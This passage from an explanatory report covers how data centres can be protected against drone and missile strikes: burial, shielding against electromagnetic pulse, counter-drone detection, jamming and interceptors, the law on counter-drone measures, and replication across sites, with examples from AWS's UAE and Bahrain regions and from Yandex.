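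Hall and Patrikeev may disagree less than it seems. On Hall's figures, burying an average data centre adds about $100 million to the cost of its shelter. If the whole facility, including power and cooling, would cost $250–330 million above ground, burial would raise the cost by 30–40%. Counting the servers makes the percentage increase smaller still, because at Linwood's $200,000 a rack, 2,000 racks would cost $400 million wherever the owner put them.

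A large company could therefore afford to bury an average-sized data centre, but the same money could pay for spare capacity elsewhere. The Corps reserved deep burial mainly for one-of-a-kind facilities such as command centres, which, unlike most cloud services, could not rely on duplicates or dispersal. Rostelecom, Russia's largest internet provider, wants to build underground data centres and is discussing a joint project with the mining company Nornickel. But a source at the company described burial as the last of three levels of protection, after a backup site and the dispersal of services over distant locations, according to Meduza's *Russian telecom giant Rostelecom to build underground data centers* (2026). The best candidates for burial are the last copies of important data and small systems that are hard to duplicate.

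### Construction time, expansion, access and flooding

Hall expects a new underground facility to take more than three years to build, compared with one and a half to three years above ground. The rock may also need drying out. The Corps describes a "conversion" phase, in which machines bring a new underground space to the right temperature and humidity before anyone installs equipment. Existing mines are quicker, and Lefdal says customers can usually move in about 12 months after signing a contract. An operator already under attack would struggle to use either option, since nobody can bury a working data centre where it stands.

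Expansion is difficult unless the designers planned for it. TechTarget's *Benefits and challenges of underground data centers* notes that the layout of an existing space can force engineers to put electrical and cooling equipment in awkward places. Lefdal has spare levels but must also plan for larger machines. Its chief commercial officer, Mats Andersson, expects that within three to four years some racks will arrive on skids three metres by six, weighing about 16 tonnes. The company is preparing wider doors and stronger floors. In a bunker with narrow tunnels, the entrance could limit which computers the operator can buy.

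Having few entrances makes it easier to keep intruders out, but harder for staff to escape and for firefighters to get in. Rubble can block a tunnel, so a site needs at least two exits far enough apart that one explosion is unlikely to close both. Smoke is also more dangerous underground because it cannot escape through a broken roof or window. The site therefore needs protected exhaust fans and a separate air supply for the escape route.

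A hall below the water table depends on pumps to remove water, whereas water above ground can often drain away by gravity. The pumps need their own backup power. A broken cooling pipe could do more damage than groundwater. At the 2.7 cubic metres a second in the earlier example, it would flood a hall of 9,300 square metres to a depth of about a metre within an hour. Keeping the sea water in a separate plant room with automatic shut-off valves greatly reduces this risk, because the freshwater circuit can then leak only the water it contains.

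### Shielding against electromagnetic pulse

Some bunkers also protect against the electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere. The pulse can damage electronics over a very wide area without any blast reaching the ground. It induces large voltages in long conductors such as power lines, which can carry the surge into a building. Soil and rock weaken the pulse somewhat but do not stop a surge that arrives along a cable.

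MIL-STD-188-125 is the US military standard for protecting ground facilities that handle critical and urgent communications. Part 1, which covers fixed sites, requires a continuous metal shield around the essential equipment. At the higher frequencies it covers, up to one gigahertz, the shield must reduce the field by at least 80 decibels, or to one ten-thousandth of its strength. Every opening also needs protection. Electrical cables pass through filters and surge arresters, and air enters through metal honeycomb whose narrow channels block the waves. Optical fibre must enter through a narrow metal tube, even though it does not conduct electricity. Engineers test the finished barrier by measuring the shielding and injecting pulses of current into the cables. The owner has to keep checking it, because a worn door seal or a new unfiltered cable can defeat it.

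Shielding a small room this way is much easier than shielding a 100 MW hall with hundreds of pipes and cables. Ordinary drones and missiles do not produce this kind of pulse, so the shielding would not have helped against the strikes of 2026.

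## Detecting, jamming and intercepting drones

Walls, soil and rock reduce the damage once a weapon has reached a site. Active defence is meant to stop the weapon before then, which requires detecting it in time. A propeller drone flying at 50 metres a second (180 km/h), about the cruising speed of the Shahed-136 that Iran and Russia use, covers five kilometres in 100 seconds. If a data centre's sensors detect it at that distance, the staff or their software have 100 seconds to establish that it is a drone, decide whether it is dangerous and respond.

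### What the sensors measure

A radar transmits pulses of radio waves and times their echoes. The delay gives the object's distance, the direction of the antenna gives its bearing, and the change in the echo's frequency, called the Doppler shift, gives its speed towards or away from the radar. Radar works in the dark and in most weather, and it can detect a drone that emits nothing. But the pulse spreads out on its way to the drone and the echo spreads out on its way back, so the returning signal weakens with the fourth power of distance. Detecting the same drone at twice the distance takes 16 times the transmitted power if nothing else about the radar changes.

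Low-flying drones are harder to detect. The Earth's curvature hides them from distant radars, which is one reason national air-defence networks can have gaps near the ground. Over the last five kilometres of a drone's approach, the curvature hardly matters, but buildings, trees and hills can still block the view, so operators put radars on roofs or masts. The ground also returns echoes, known as clutter, that can be much stronger than the drone's. Software removes echoes from anything that isn't moving, but those from birds, cars, swaying trees and the data centre's own rows of spinning cooling fans remain.

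Some radars also analyse the faint flicker that propeller blades add to an echo, which differs from the flicker caused by a bird's wings. Ernst's guide for security teams, *Drone Threat to Data Centers*, says this "micro-Doppler" analysis distinguishes targets better but makes the system more expensive and complicated.

Radio-frequency receivers pick up the signals between a drone and its pilot. One receiver may give a direction, and several together can locate the drone and sometimes the pilot. They can also read Remote ID, an identification signal that US rules require most drones to broadcast. But a receiver may detect nothing from a drone that flies a preprogrammed route without a pilot, or from a short-range drone steered through an optical fibre that unwinds behind it. Crenshaw and Roberti (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Department of Homeland Security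 and Department of Justice*, also point out that people with criminal aims are the least likely to broadcast Remote ID. Receivers are therefore much less useful against a military attack than against careless hobbyists.

Ordinary and infrared cameras can show what an object is and whether it is carrying anything. A Shahed-136 is about 2.5 metres across, so at five kilometres it looks as wide as a coin 50 metres away. A camera has to zoom in to identify something that small, which narrows its view so much that another sensor has to aim it. Fog, rain and dust can also block the camera's view.

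Microphones pick up a drone's engine noise, which software compares with stored examples. The microphones are cheap and can detect a drone behind a building. But sound takes about 15 seconds to travel five kilometres, while the drone flies another 730 metres, and the noise of a data centre's chillers can drown out the engine. Microphones work better when they are spread over a wide area away from the site. Ukraine tracks incoming drones with a network of thousands of microphones.

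### False alarms

Operators combine sensors partly because each one misses some drones and partly to reduce false alarms. Suppose a radar tracks 1,000 moving objects a day and mistakes 1% of them for drones. The guards would get ten false alarms a day and might soon start to ignore all alarms. If a camera checks each alarm and wrongly confirms one in 20, the guards would get one false alarm every two days on average.

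Requiring both sensors to agree also means missing more real drones. If the radar detects 95% of them and the camera confirms 90% of those, the site reacts to only about 86%, and fewer in fog. A sensible system therefore lets a very clear radar track trigger an alarm without the camera. The arithmetic also holds only if the sensors make different mistakes, but a light aircraft flying off its usual route could trigger both.

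Ernst recommends Remote ID receivers as a baseline, with more sensors at higher-risk sites. That is reasonable for an American operator who is mainly worried about small commercial drones. In the Gulf, where the attacking drones are military, starting with radar would make more sense.

### Using the 100 seconds

The steps before an alarm use up part of the warning time. This table assumes fairly quick equipment and an alert operator:

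| Time since detection | Drone's distance | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 5 km | The radar receives the first clear echo. |
| 10 seconds | 4.5 km | The software has a steady track and turns a camera towards it. |
| 25 seconds | 3.75 km | The operator recognises an attack drone. |
| 30 seconds | 3.5 km | The alarm sounds in the building. |
| 100 seconds | 0 | The drone arrives. |

That leaves 70 seconds, enough for a person walking quickly, at 1.5 metres a second, to cover 105 metres. An average data centre covers 9,300 square metres, or about 96 metres a side if it is square, so one central shelter could serve the whole building. A large campus needs a shelter in every building.

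Faster weapons leave much less time. *Iran conflict 2026* (Binnie, 2026), from the defence publisher Janes, reports that the UAE displayed the remains of a jet-powered Shahed-238, among other Iranian weapons, at a briefing on 3 March 2026. A jet drone flying at 150 metres a second would cover the five kilometres in 33 seconds and arrive just after the alarm.

National warning systems can detect drones much further away than a site's own sensors can. A propeller drone detected 100 kilometres away is still 33 minutes from the site. On 18 August 2026 residents of Dubai and Sharjah received an alert about a missile threat, soon followed by an all-clear, as reported in The National's *UAE air defence systems respond to missile threat* (2026). Such an alert covers whole cities, so an operator cannot tell from it whether its own building is in danger, but it gives staff time to take shelter before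 the site's sensors detect anything.

Software can respond to a warning faster than people can. If a copy of a service is already running elsewhere, the operator can redirect new requests to it within seconds and stop sending new jobs to the threatened building. Copying the data takes far longer. At a combined link speed of one terabit a second, 500 terabytes would take more than an hour, so a short warning mainly helps customers who have already made copies.

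The operator of an AI training run can save a checkpoint, a copy of the model's current state from which training can resume. A checkpoint for a model with a trillion parameters might be around 14 terabytes. Sending it off-site over the same links would take 112 seconds, which is slightly too long. Sending it to protected storage elsewhere on the campus, over a connection ten times faster, would take 11 seconds.

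How certain the operator needs to be before acting depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Redirecting traffic causes little disruption and is easy to reverse, so software could do it at every credible alarm. Closing the outside-air dampers keeps smoke out but soon overheats the halls, so the operator needs better evidence before doing it. Ernst advises operators to decide beforehand who gets the alert, in what order, and what each person may do. A security guard who has to phone a manager for permission could use up the whole 70 seconds.

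### Jamming

A jammer transmits noise on the frequencies that a drone receives, so the drone can no longer pick out the real signal. If a pilot is flying it by radio, it may hover, land or return to its starting point, depending on its programming. A long-range attack drone often flies without a remote pilot, but it may navigate by satellite. Satellite signals are very weak by the time they reach the ground, so a jammer can drown them out fairly easily. The drone then has to rely on its other instruments and gradually drifts off course. A related technique, spoofing, sends false satellite signals to give the drone the wrong position.

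Jamming costs little more than electricity for each drone, and one jammer can affect all the drones within range, but only if they depend on the jammed signal. Many military drones also have antennas and backup navigation designed to resist jamming. A jammer on a data centre's roof has little time to push a drone off course, and a drone that strays by 40 metres in the last few kilometres can still hit a building 100 metres across. Jamming satellite navigation is more useful when it starts far from the target, which a government generally has to organise.

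Jamming can also disrupt aircraft and ships, which navigate by satellite, and Wi-Fi, which shares frequencies with some drone control links. Many data centres get precise time from satellites through rooftop antennas, so an operator that jammed those signals would need accurate backup clocks.

### Interceptor drones

An interceptor drone flies into the attacking drone or explodes beside it. Radar guides it most of the way, and an onboard camera usually steers it for the last part. Ukraine has used interceptors widely against Shaheds because they are much cheaper than missiles. StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2026) lists three that the United States has developed and tested: Bumblebee, Perseus and Merops.

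The 100-second example shows why early detection is so important. *Impact launches Air Defense as a Service* (EDR Magazine, 2026) is a press release in which the American start-up Impact Drones advertises an interceptor with a top speed of 300 km/h, or 83 metres a second. If the interceptor took off when the alarm sounded and reached full speed at once, it would meet the attacker about 2.2 kilometres from the site. If it missed, a second interceptor launched immediately would meet the drone at 1.4 kilometres. If authorising the first launch took 30 seconds longer, the first interceptor would meet the drone at 1.25 kilometres, and a second attempt would be much harder. A jet drone would be over the site before the interceptor had gone far.

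The defender needs at least one interceptor for each drone, and more to allow for misses. Each interceptor also needs its own guidance, so a system that handles one drone well may struggle with ten.

### Guns, missiles and directed energy

Guns are effective over a few kilometres at most. Suppose a gun can reach two kilometres and needs ten seconds to aim at and destroy each drone. A drone flying towards it at 50 metres a second is within range for 40 seconds, so the gun could destroy four arriving together, but a fifth would get through. Shells that explode near the target need less precise aim, but they cost more than ordinary ammunition.

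Interceptor missiles reach further and can stop faster weapons, including some ballistic missiles, but they are expensive. The UAE reported stopping 1,385 drones by 10 March 2026. Firing one $1 million missile at each would have cost about $1.4 billion, and crews often fire two. Factories also take a long time to replace missiles, so repeated attacks by cheap drones can deplete the stock that a country needs to stop more dangerous weapons.

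Lasers burn through a drone's structure or damage its sensors. The beam has to stay on the same spot for seconds, and cloud, fog or dust weakens it, which is a serious problem in the Gulf. A laser handles one target at a time, whereas a high-power microwave device can disrupt the electronics of several drones with one pulse. The microwave device has a short range, and an operator would have to keep the pulse from reaching its own servers.

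| Response | Approximate cost per engagement | When many drones arrive together |
|---|---|---|
| Jamming | Little more than electricity | Can affect all drones that use the jammed signal |
| Interceptor drone | A few thousand to about $15,000 | Needs at least one interceptor per drone |
| Gun | Hundreds to tens of thousands of dollars in ammunition | Each gun fires at one drone at a time |
| Missile | About $30,000 for a small guided rocket, $4 million for a Patriot missile | Stocks may run out |
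| Laser | About £10 ($13), by the British government's estimate for its DragonFire laser | Each laser hits one drone at a time |
| High-power microwave | Little more than electricity | Can affect several drones at close range |

These figures exclude radars, crews and the weapons themselves, which can make up most of the expense. If a laser costs millions to buy and is fired only twice a year, each shot is expensive even if firing it costs £10.

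### Falling debris

A drone still comes down somewhere after a defender stops it. If jamming makes it crash, its warhead may be intact. An interceptor or missile may detonate the warhead in the air, but the interceptor or missile also scatters fragments and adds its own wreckage. Shells that miss fall to the ground too. On 31 March 2026, debris from an interception injured people in southern Dubai, according to News On AIR's *UAE Air defence systems remain on high alert* (2026).

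If a drone is intercepted 300 metres up while flying at 50 metres a second, its wreckage takes nearly eight seconds to fall and could travel almost 400 metres further, ignoring air resistance. An interception 200 metres short of the building could therefore still drop burning wreckage on the roof. Stopping the drone more than a kilometre away protects the data centre better, but in a city the wreckage may land on somebody's home. A site with its own interceptors still needs screens, fire compartments and sheltered equipment.

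### How many drones got through in the UAE

In March, the UAE's defence ministry published running totals that separated the drones it intercepted from those that fell inside the country. Aletihad, an Abu Dhabi newspaper, reported the last of these breakdowns, for 10 March, in *UAE air defences intercept 8 ballistic missiles, 26 UAVs* (2026). The totals for 1 and 9 March come from other Aletihad reports (2026), and those for 3 March come from Binnie.

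| Total from 28 February to | Detected | Intercepted | Fell in the UAE | Share that fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | 541 | 506 | 35 | 6.5% |
| 3 March | 812 | 755 | 57 | 7.0% |
| 9 March | 1,440 | 1,359 | 81 | 5.6% |
| 10 March | 1,475 | 1,385 | 90 | 6.1% |

By these figures, about one drone in 16 got past the defences, but the share varied widely from day to day. On 9 March one of 18 got through, according to Aletihad, and the next day nine of 35 did, or about a quarter.

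Later totals are less useful because the ministry changed how it presented them. *UAE Air Defences Intercept Six Ballistic Missiles, Seven Cruise Missiles, 39 Uavs* (2026), from the state news agency WAM, reports 1,514 drones "intercepted" by 11 March. That total equals the 1,475 detected by the previous day plus 39 more, so it must include the 90 that fell. *الدفاعات الجوية الإماراتية تعاملت مع 12 صاروخاً باليستياً و3 صواريخ جوالة* (2026), from الإمارات اليوم, reports that the defences had "dealt with" 2,260 drones by 4 May but does not say how many got through. Air defences were in action again in July, as Pavithran reported for Gulf News in *UAE air defences intercept missiles and drones amid ongoing threats*.

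The March breakdown also has weaknesses. It comes from a government with an interest in reassuring people, and it omits drones that nobody detected. A drone that "fell" may have landed in empty desert, and debris from an intercepted drone may have caused damage. The ministry's 1 March statement said 21 drones had struck civilian targets. Amazon's two UAE sites were hit the same day.

Even a 94% interception rate leaves a data centre exposed to repeated attack. If ten drones fly towards one site and each independently has a 6% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one arrives is about 46%. With 20 drones, it is 71%. The real chances could be higher, because defenders must divide their attention among drones that arrive together, or lower at a site with good defences of its own.

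A commercial operator with a few interceptors on a roof is unlikely to do better than the UAE's national defences, at least against military drones. Military sites have also taken losses. According to Newsweek's *Trump administration expands federal effort to combat drone threats* (2026), by the end of August the Associated Press had counted over 115 attacks that damaged or destroyed structures at 26 bases and other sites with US equipment. Iran or its allies claimed all of the attacks.

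### American law

In the United States, a private data-centre owner can watch for drones but cannot legally interfere with them. Section 333 of the Communications Act forbids anyone to interfere wilfully with licensed radio communications, which covers most jamming. The Aircraft Sabotage Act makes it a crime to damage or disable an aircraft, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) counts drones as aircraft. *Navigating the SAFER SKIES Act*, by the security consultancy Guidepost Solutions, confirms that interfering with a drone in flight is still a federal crime for private companies.

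The SAFER SKIES Act, in force since December 2025, gave trained state and local police some powers previously held by only a few federal agencies. They can now protect critical infrastructure, among other things, from drones that pose a credible threat. The detailed rules took effect on 1 July 2026. According to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ and DHS Issue Interim Final Rule* (2026), officers can qualify online to detect drones, but must train in person at an FBI centre before disabling or seizing one. Their agency has to give 30 days' notice of an operation, submit a plan a week before it starts, and tell air traffic control within five minutes of switching on the equipment.

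Police could work within those rules to protect a data centre during a period of known danger, but the rules are little help to a security guard who has just seen a drone on a screen and has 70 seconds to respond. Also, few officers have the training. Crenshaw and Roberti complain that staff from only 46 agencies had completed the FBI course by July.

Even police jamming has an uncertain legal basis. On 2 July the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) gave qualifying agencies permission for 180 days, until about the end of December 2026, and ruled that they could share the federal government's immunity from Section 333. In August CTIA, the trade association for mobile-phone companies, asked the FCC to reconsider. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *CTIA Seeks Reconsideration of Four C-UAS Actions* (2026), CTIA argues that Congress chose not to exempt local agencies from Section 333 and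 that the FCC has not done enough to protect lawful communications.

Detection raises fewer legal problems, but the law is not entirely settled. The July rules list radar, cameras, infrared and microphones as needing no special authority, but omit radio receivers. Crenshaw and Roberti want the government to confirm that wiretapping laws do not apply to receivers that collect only data such as a drone's position and speed. Their organisation lobbies for business, but their point is fair. In May 2026 the FAA itself proposed letting owners of fixed sites apply for flight restrictions overhead, provided they can receive Remote ID signals. Such a restriction would make an intruder easier to recognise, but would not give the owner any power to stop it.

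Congress has considered going further. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Critical Infrastructure Airspace Defense Act* (2026), a bill drafted in June, finds that private owners lack clear authority to detect, track and stop drones by themselves. The Senate version, which Tom Cotton introduced in April, would let trained and certified staff at high-risk sites disrupt threatening drones, according to Congress.wiki's *Critical Infrastructure Airspace Defense Act* (2026). It would also protect them from lawsuits unless they were grossly negligent or committed wilful misconduct.

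In November five federal departments agreed on a common process for evaluating and deploying counter-drone technology. Newsroom America's *Five Federal Agencies Expand Counter-Drone Effort to Protect U.S. Airspace* (2026) says the work builds on a completed aviation-safety assessment of a military laser. The agreement does not change what a private owner may do.

### France, Ukraine, the UAE and Russia

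A French law passed in August 2026 lets approved operators of critical infrastructure, and their contractors, detect, jam and shoot down drones in designated areas, according to Newtalk's *無人機攻進歐洲* (2026), a Taiwanese summary of a Reuters investigation. EconoTimes' *France Sets Limits on Drone Defense as Germany, Austria Weigh New Powers* (2026) explains that a designated operator must seek permission to act near a protected site. The sites due to receive equipment before 2027 include some belonging to the electricity company EDF and the railway company SNCF. A data centre would first have to get onto the government's list.

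Other European countries are also extending powers to bring down drones, or considering it. Poland lets designated security staff destroy, disable or take over drones in restricted zones around important energy sites, while Germany and Austria are considering new powers for companies. Reuters' *Europe weighs giving utilities, infrastructure companies more powers to bring down drones* (2026), based on more than 30 interviews, found that the technology was developing faster than the rules on who may use it. It is still unclear who would pay if a company shot down a drone and it injured somebody. Some Finnish energy companies would rather leave the job to the police and the army.

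Under an experimental scheme that Ukraine's government approved in November 2025, critical-infrastructure companies can form their own air-defence groups, which operate under the air force's command. This addresses the danger that gunners in a purely private system might fire on friendly drones and aircraft they don't recognise.

In the UAE, the armed forces carry out interceptions, and the government does not appear to have published a scheme like the French one for private companies. The revised plan for the UAE-US AI Campus may test this arrangement. Three people told Reuters that the redesign included drone and missile interceptors and jamming equipment, according to The Straits Times, but it is unclear from the report whether the military or the campus's owners would operate them.

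A decree that President Vladimir Putin signed in late August 2026 allows the Russian government to temporarily take control of critical infrastructure if its operator fails to protect it adequately, including from drones. Antoniuk reports that the new rules also affect data centres, especially those that serve government agencies and banks.

### Services on offer

Commercial suppliers have been quick to advertise to data centres. Reinvantage reports that operators are installing counter-drone systems and cites DroneShield, which sells packages of several sensors. It also describes zones around facilities in which equipment disrupts drones automatically. A private owner in the United States could legally buy many of the sensors but could not legally run such a zone. Reinvantage adds that Novva Data Centers has deployed autonomous security drones from Nightingale Security. Such drones usually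 patrol with cameras, so they can inspect an intruder but can't necessarily stop one.

Impact Drones sells drone interception as a subscription that covers hardware, reloads and monitoring. Its interceptors sit unattended in a sealed box at the customer's site. When sensors detect a hostile drone, an interceptor breaks through the lid and rams it, steering by camera if satellite signals are unavailable. The company launched the service in August 2026 and planned its first pilot deployments for that year's third quarter. It intends to start outside the United States while American law develops, according to a report quoted in *GBAD*, a thread on the Canadian forum Army.ca.

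The company says the interceptor has a "hardware lineage" proven in combat in Ukraine, and its listing on the website of its investor, Y Combinator (2026), refers to the "same class of interceptor" shooting down Shaheds there. Neither statement means that the boxed system itself has shot down Shaheds. The listing also mentions more than $180 million in signed letters of intent, which are usually not binding orders, and lists two employees. A faster, jet-powered model, with a design speed of 825 km/h, was still in development in August.

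Impact's cost comparison is partly right. The company compares its product with weapons that cost $1 million or more a shot. Large missiles cost that much, but guns, guided rockets and other interceptor drones do not. Impact puts the price of the attacking drone at $50,000 in the press release and $30,000 in the listing, and says only that its own interceptor costs about the same or less.

Government trials should eventually provide better evidence. France is evaluating 17 systems, including jammers and interceptor drones, at a former flight-test base south of Paris. *DHS tests counter-drone weapons on reservation with focus on kinetic options* (Brest, 2026) reports that the US Department of Homeland Security recently tested several technologies, focusing on those that physically hit the drone. A data-centre operator choosing a system would want to know how often it hits fast drones, how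 well it works in fog or dust, and what happens when several drones arrive together. Impact's published material doesn't cover any of this, so a cautious buyer would ask for a trial at its own site before relying on the service.

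## Keeping data and services running from distant sites

No wall or interceptor can guarantee that a data centre survives an attack, but its services can continue if the owner keeps copies of the data and spare computers far enough away. Greater distance makes copying slower and more expensive, so the owner has to decide how much recent data it can tolerate losing and how long the services can be offline.

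### Why availability zones sit close together

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so every 100 km of cable adds about one millisecond to a round trip. Cables rarely run straight, so the delay is usually longer than the distance on a map suggests.

The delay matters most for synchronous replication, in which a write counts as complete only when the second site has confirmed it. When a customer pays a bill, for example, the bank's database records the payment at the first site, sends it to the second and waits for confirmation before telling the customer the payment has gone through. If a missile destroys the first site a moment later, the second already has the payment. This meets a recovery point objective of zero, meaning the bank loses no confirmed data.

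The wait also limits how quickly the database can make changes that depend on one another. If it has to finish one change to an account before starting the next, the cable alone sets these limits:

| Cable between the sites | Minimum round trip | Most successive changes per second |
|---|---|---|
| 50 km | 0.5 ms | 2,000 |
| 100 km | 1 ms | 1,000 |
| 1,000 km | 10 ms | 100 |
| 5,000 km | 50 ms | 20 |

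Dubai and Frankfurt are nearly 5,000 km apart in a straight line, so each confirmation between them would take at least about 50 milliseconds. A purchase that needed ten confirmations in a row would take at least half a second. A database can change many different accounts at once, so its total output need not fall in proportion to the delay. But a record that everybody wants to change, such as the number of concert tickets left, would become a bottleneck.

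Cloud companies therefore build a region's zones close together, and Amazon keeps all of them within 100 km of one another. Yandex put a new zone beside its existing one in the Vladimir region for the same reason. Yandex Cloud's *Infrastructure updates* promised a delay of less than a millisecond between the two and recommended them for payments and ticket bookings. Such distances can keep a fire or a burst pipe from affecting more than one zone, but the same long-range drones can reach every zone. In October 2026, however, drones hit only one of Yandex's two Vladimir sites.

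With synchronous replication, if the second site stops responding, the first must either refuse new writes, which halts the service, or continue with a single copy. Many databases avoid this choice by using three sites and requiring a majority (two of the three) to confirm each write. Customers then hardly notice the loss of one site. If two sites fail, the third normally stops accepting changes, even if all its machines work, because it no longer has a majority. Without this rule, two sites that had lost contact with each other could each accept changes and record different balances for the same account.

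### Copying data with a delay

In asynchronous replication, the first site confirms each write immediately and copies it to the second site afterwards. Customers do not wait for the second site, so it can be on another continent. But if an attack destroys the first site, any writes that had not yet reached the second are lost.

The copy is often only seconds behind, but it falls further behind when data arrives faster than the link can carry it. Suppose a company produces 10 gigabytes a minute during its busiest hour and has a link that carries one gigabit a second, or 7.5 gigabytes a minute. By the end of the hour, 150 gigabytes are waiting to be sent, which is the last 15 minutes of data. A company with a five-minute recovery point objective would have missed it after 20 minutes. The link therefore has to be big enough for peak traffic, and someone has to monitor the backlog.

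Operators can combine the two methods by copying data synchronously between nearby zones and asynchronously to a distant region. They then lose no data in an ordinary fault, and perhaps the last few seconds of data if the whole primary region fails.

Neither method replaces a backup, which is a copy of the data saved at a fixed moment. Replication copies a mistaken deletion or a hacker's changes to every site. An operator can undo that damage only by restoring an earlier copy, preferably one that ordinary administrator accounts cannot erase.

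### Backup, standby and active-active designs

The ways of recovering at a distant site differ mainly in how much is already running there before the disaster. The times in this table are typical, and any particular system may do better or worse:

| Design | What runs at the distant site | Recovery point | Recovery time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup only | Nothing, only stored copies | Hours to a day | Hours to days | Mostly storage |
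| Warm standby | An up-to-date database and a few servers | Seconds to minutes | Minutes to hours | Storage and a fraction of the computers |
| Hot standby | A complete duplicate, ready to take over | Seconds | Minutes | About double |
| Active-active | A full share of the normal work | Zero to seconds | Seconds to minutes | Double with two sites, less per site with more, plus complex software |

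Backups are cheap, but restoring them can be slow. Moving 500 terabytes over a 10-gigabit-per-second link takes more than four and a half days, and the customer also needs computers to load it onto. After an attack on a large provider, thousands of other customers may want to rent the same machines.

A standby site avoids most of that wait, but switching to it still takes several steps. Staff or software must confirm that the main site has failed, make the standby database the official one, start enough servers and redirect users. If the main site was only cut off and comes back during the switch, both sites may accept changes, so some companies prefer to have a person approve the switch, even though this adds minutes. Yandex Cloud advises customers who cannot tolerate a long outage to prepare a second environment in another region, on their own premises or with another company. They must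 decide in advance whether it will run continuously or start on demand.

In an active-active design, every site serves users all the time, so the operator knows that each one works. However, sites may accept conflicting changes to the same data, such as when two people on different continents buy the last seat on a flight within milliseconds of each other. One common solution is to give each account a home site that handles all its changes, and move the account only if that site fails.

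Dropbox, the file-storage company, shows how long the work can take. According to Dropbox's *That time we unplugged a data center to test our disaster readiness*, its system for storing file contents could already withstand the loss of a region, but its metadata, such as file names and owners, depended on San Jose, California. Dropbox first moved its metadata operations to a standby site in 2015, as a step towards running them in several places at once.

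### When zones fail together

The benefit of having several zones depends on how likely they are to fail together. Suppose a region has three zones, each with a 1% chance of being lost in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of losing exactly two is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99, or 0.0297%. The chance of losing all three is one in a million, so the chance of losing at least two is about 0.03%. A service that needs two working zones would therefore fail about once in 3,400 years.

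Now add a 0.5% yearly chance of a single attack that disables two zones:

1 − (1 − 0.0003) × (1 − 0.005) ≈ 0.0053

The chance of losing at least two zones rises roughly 18-fold, to about 0.53%, or once in 190 years. The attack accounts for nearly all of that risk. Making each zone more reliable would barely help. If better generators and fire protection halved each zone's 1% chance of failure, the total would fall only from 0.53% to 0.51%.

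Nobody knows the real chance of an attack, and the 0.5% is only an illustration. But an attack is the larger risk whenever its yearly chance exceeds 0.03%, so the conclusion does not depend much on the exact figure. Before 2026, many operators might reasonably have put the chance below 0.03% for a site in the Gulf, but few would now.

A copy in another region reduces the risk far more. If that region has a 1% chance of being lost, independently of the first, the chance of losing both falls to about 0.005%. But if there is even a 0.1% chance that one war disables both regions, the chance of losing both is about 0.1%, or 20 times as high. Customers in the UAE who kept backups in Amazon's Bahrain region would have had this problem, since Iran damaged both regions at the start of the same war.

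A single fault can disable redundant systems even without an attack. DatacenterDynamics reports that a Yandex data centre near Moscow lost power in March 2025, although it had two independent lines and needed only one, because both came from a substation that failed. Shared software can also make separate zones fail together. According to AWS, theQ program that updates its database service's internet addresses ran as separate copies in three zones, but all of them worked from a single regional plan. In October 2025 two of the copies interfered with each other and erased the service's address in Northern Virginia, so customers could not reach the database even though every building was intact.

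### What Amazon's customers lost

AWS announced on 15 September 2026 that it could not restore data held only in mec1-az2, the UAE zone where the first fire broke out, or data held only in the Bahrain region.

AWS said the damage in Bahrain had affected several zones and "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand", as quoted in CircleID's *AWS Says Iran Strikes Caused Permanent Customer Data Loss*. Multi-AZ services keep copies in more than one availability zone. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) reports that a second Bahrain zone failed in April and took the whole region offline.

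Customers' chances of recovering their data therefore depended on where they kept their copies. A virtual disk on AWS normally exists in a single zone, so a small business that rented one server in mec1-az2 and never backed it up has probably lost everything on it. AWS spreads most S3 files over at least three zones and was still working on this regional data in the UAE, but in Bahrain spreading the data over several zones was not enough.

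Most customers restarted their operations in other regions by "restoring backups or copying data that remained accessible", according to an AWS statement quoted in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026). This is fairly strong evidence for keeping copies outside the region, but it comes from AWS, and "most" is vague. CircleID notes that AWS has not disclosed how much data was lost or how many customers lost data. Customers that restarted their operations could still be missing years of records.

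Copying data out after the strikes was harder than restoring a backup. AWS told customers on 2 March to move important data elsewhere, but S3 was unreliable with two UAE zones offline, The Stack reported that day. The third zone was working normally, but some of its services were affected because they depended on the other two, according to the AWS updates collected in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident*. AWS also limited how many new servers customers could start in the UAE, according to IsDown, another outage tracker. A plan to move everything into the surviving zone could therefore have failed for lack of servers.

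Customers in Bahrain had about a month between the first damage and the failure of the second zone, and those who copied their data abroad in that time may have saved it. By 30 April, AWS had stopped charging for the damaged regions and expected repairs to take several months, though waiting for them may have looked reasonable at first. AWS plans to give its next update on Bahrain in early 2027.

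### Spare capacity at Yandex

Amazon's customers could move their data and services to its data centres on other continents. Yandex had set up some servers in Kazakhstan in 2024, but its six data centres were all in western Russia, and its drills had prepared it to lose only one of them.

The spare capacity an operator needs depends on how many sites it has and how many it wants to be able to lose. If n equal sites share the work and the operator wants to survive the loss of k of them, each can run at no more than (n − k)/n of its capacity. With six sites, the limit is 83% to survive one loss, 67% for two and 50% for three. Preparing for three losses instead of one takes two-thirds more computers for the same amount of work.

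A cheaper approach is to fill the spare machines with work that can wait, such as processing old videos, and stop that work in an emergency. The operator has to rank its services beforehand, because almost every team will consider its own services essential. It also has to check that no essential service depends on one it plans to switch off.

By 11 October Yandex was gradually restoring search, maps, taxis and email, with some functions missing. The Insider reported that business customers could use only part of the usual computing capacity and that Yandex restricted requests for more. Some databases and the cloud's monitoring system were also failing. These problems are consistent with Yandex having run out of spare capacity, although damaged data and broken links between services could have caused some of them.

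After the first two strikes, Yandex also made agreements with its competitors VK Cloud, Selectel and K2Cloud to speed up the transfer of its customers. Meduza reports that K2Cloud had three zones in Moscow and one in St Petersburg, while Selectel had its own sites in both cities and a partner's in Novosibirsk. Renting from a rival protects a customer against the failure of one company, but helps little if the attacker targets the whole industry. A week after the third Yandex strike, drones reached a VK data centre near St Petersburg. Novosibirsk, about 2,800 km east of Moscow, is a safer place for a backup, and VK also has two zones in Kazakhstan.

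Yandex said its three supercomputers had survived undamaged and that it was setting them up at new sites, according to Meduza's *Yandex moves all three of its supercomputers to new site* (2026). Moving the machines themselves rescues expensive equipment, but it takes far too long to keep a service running.

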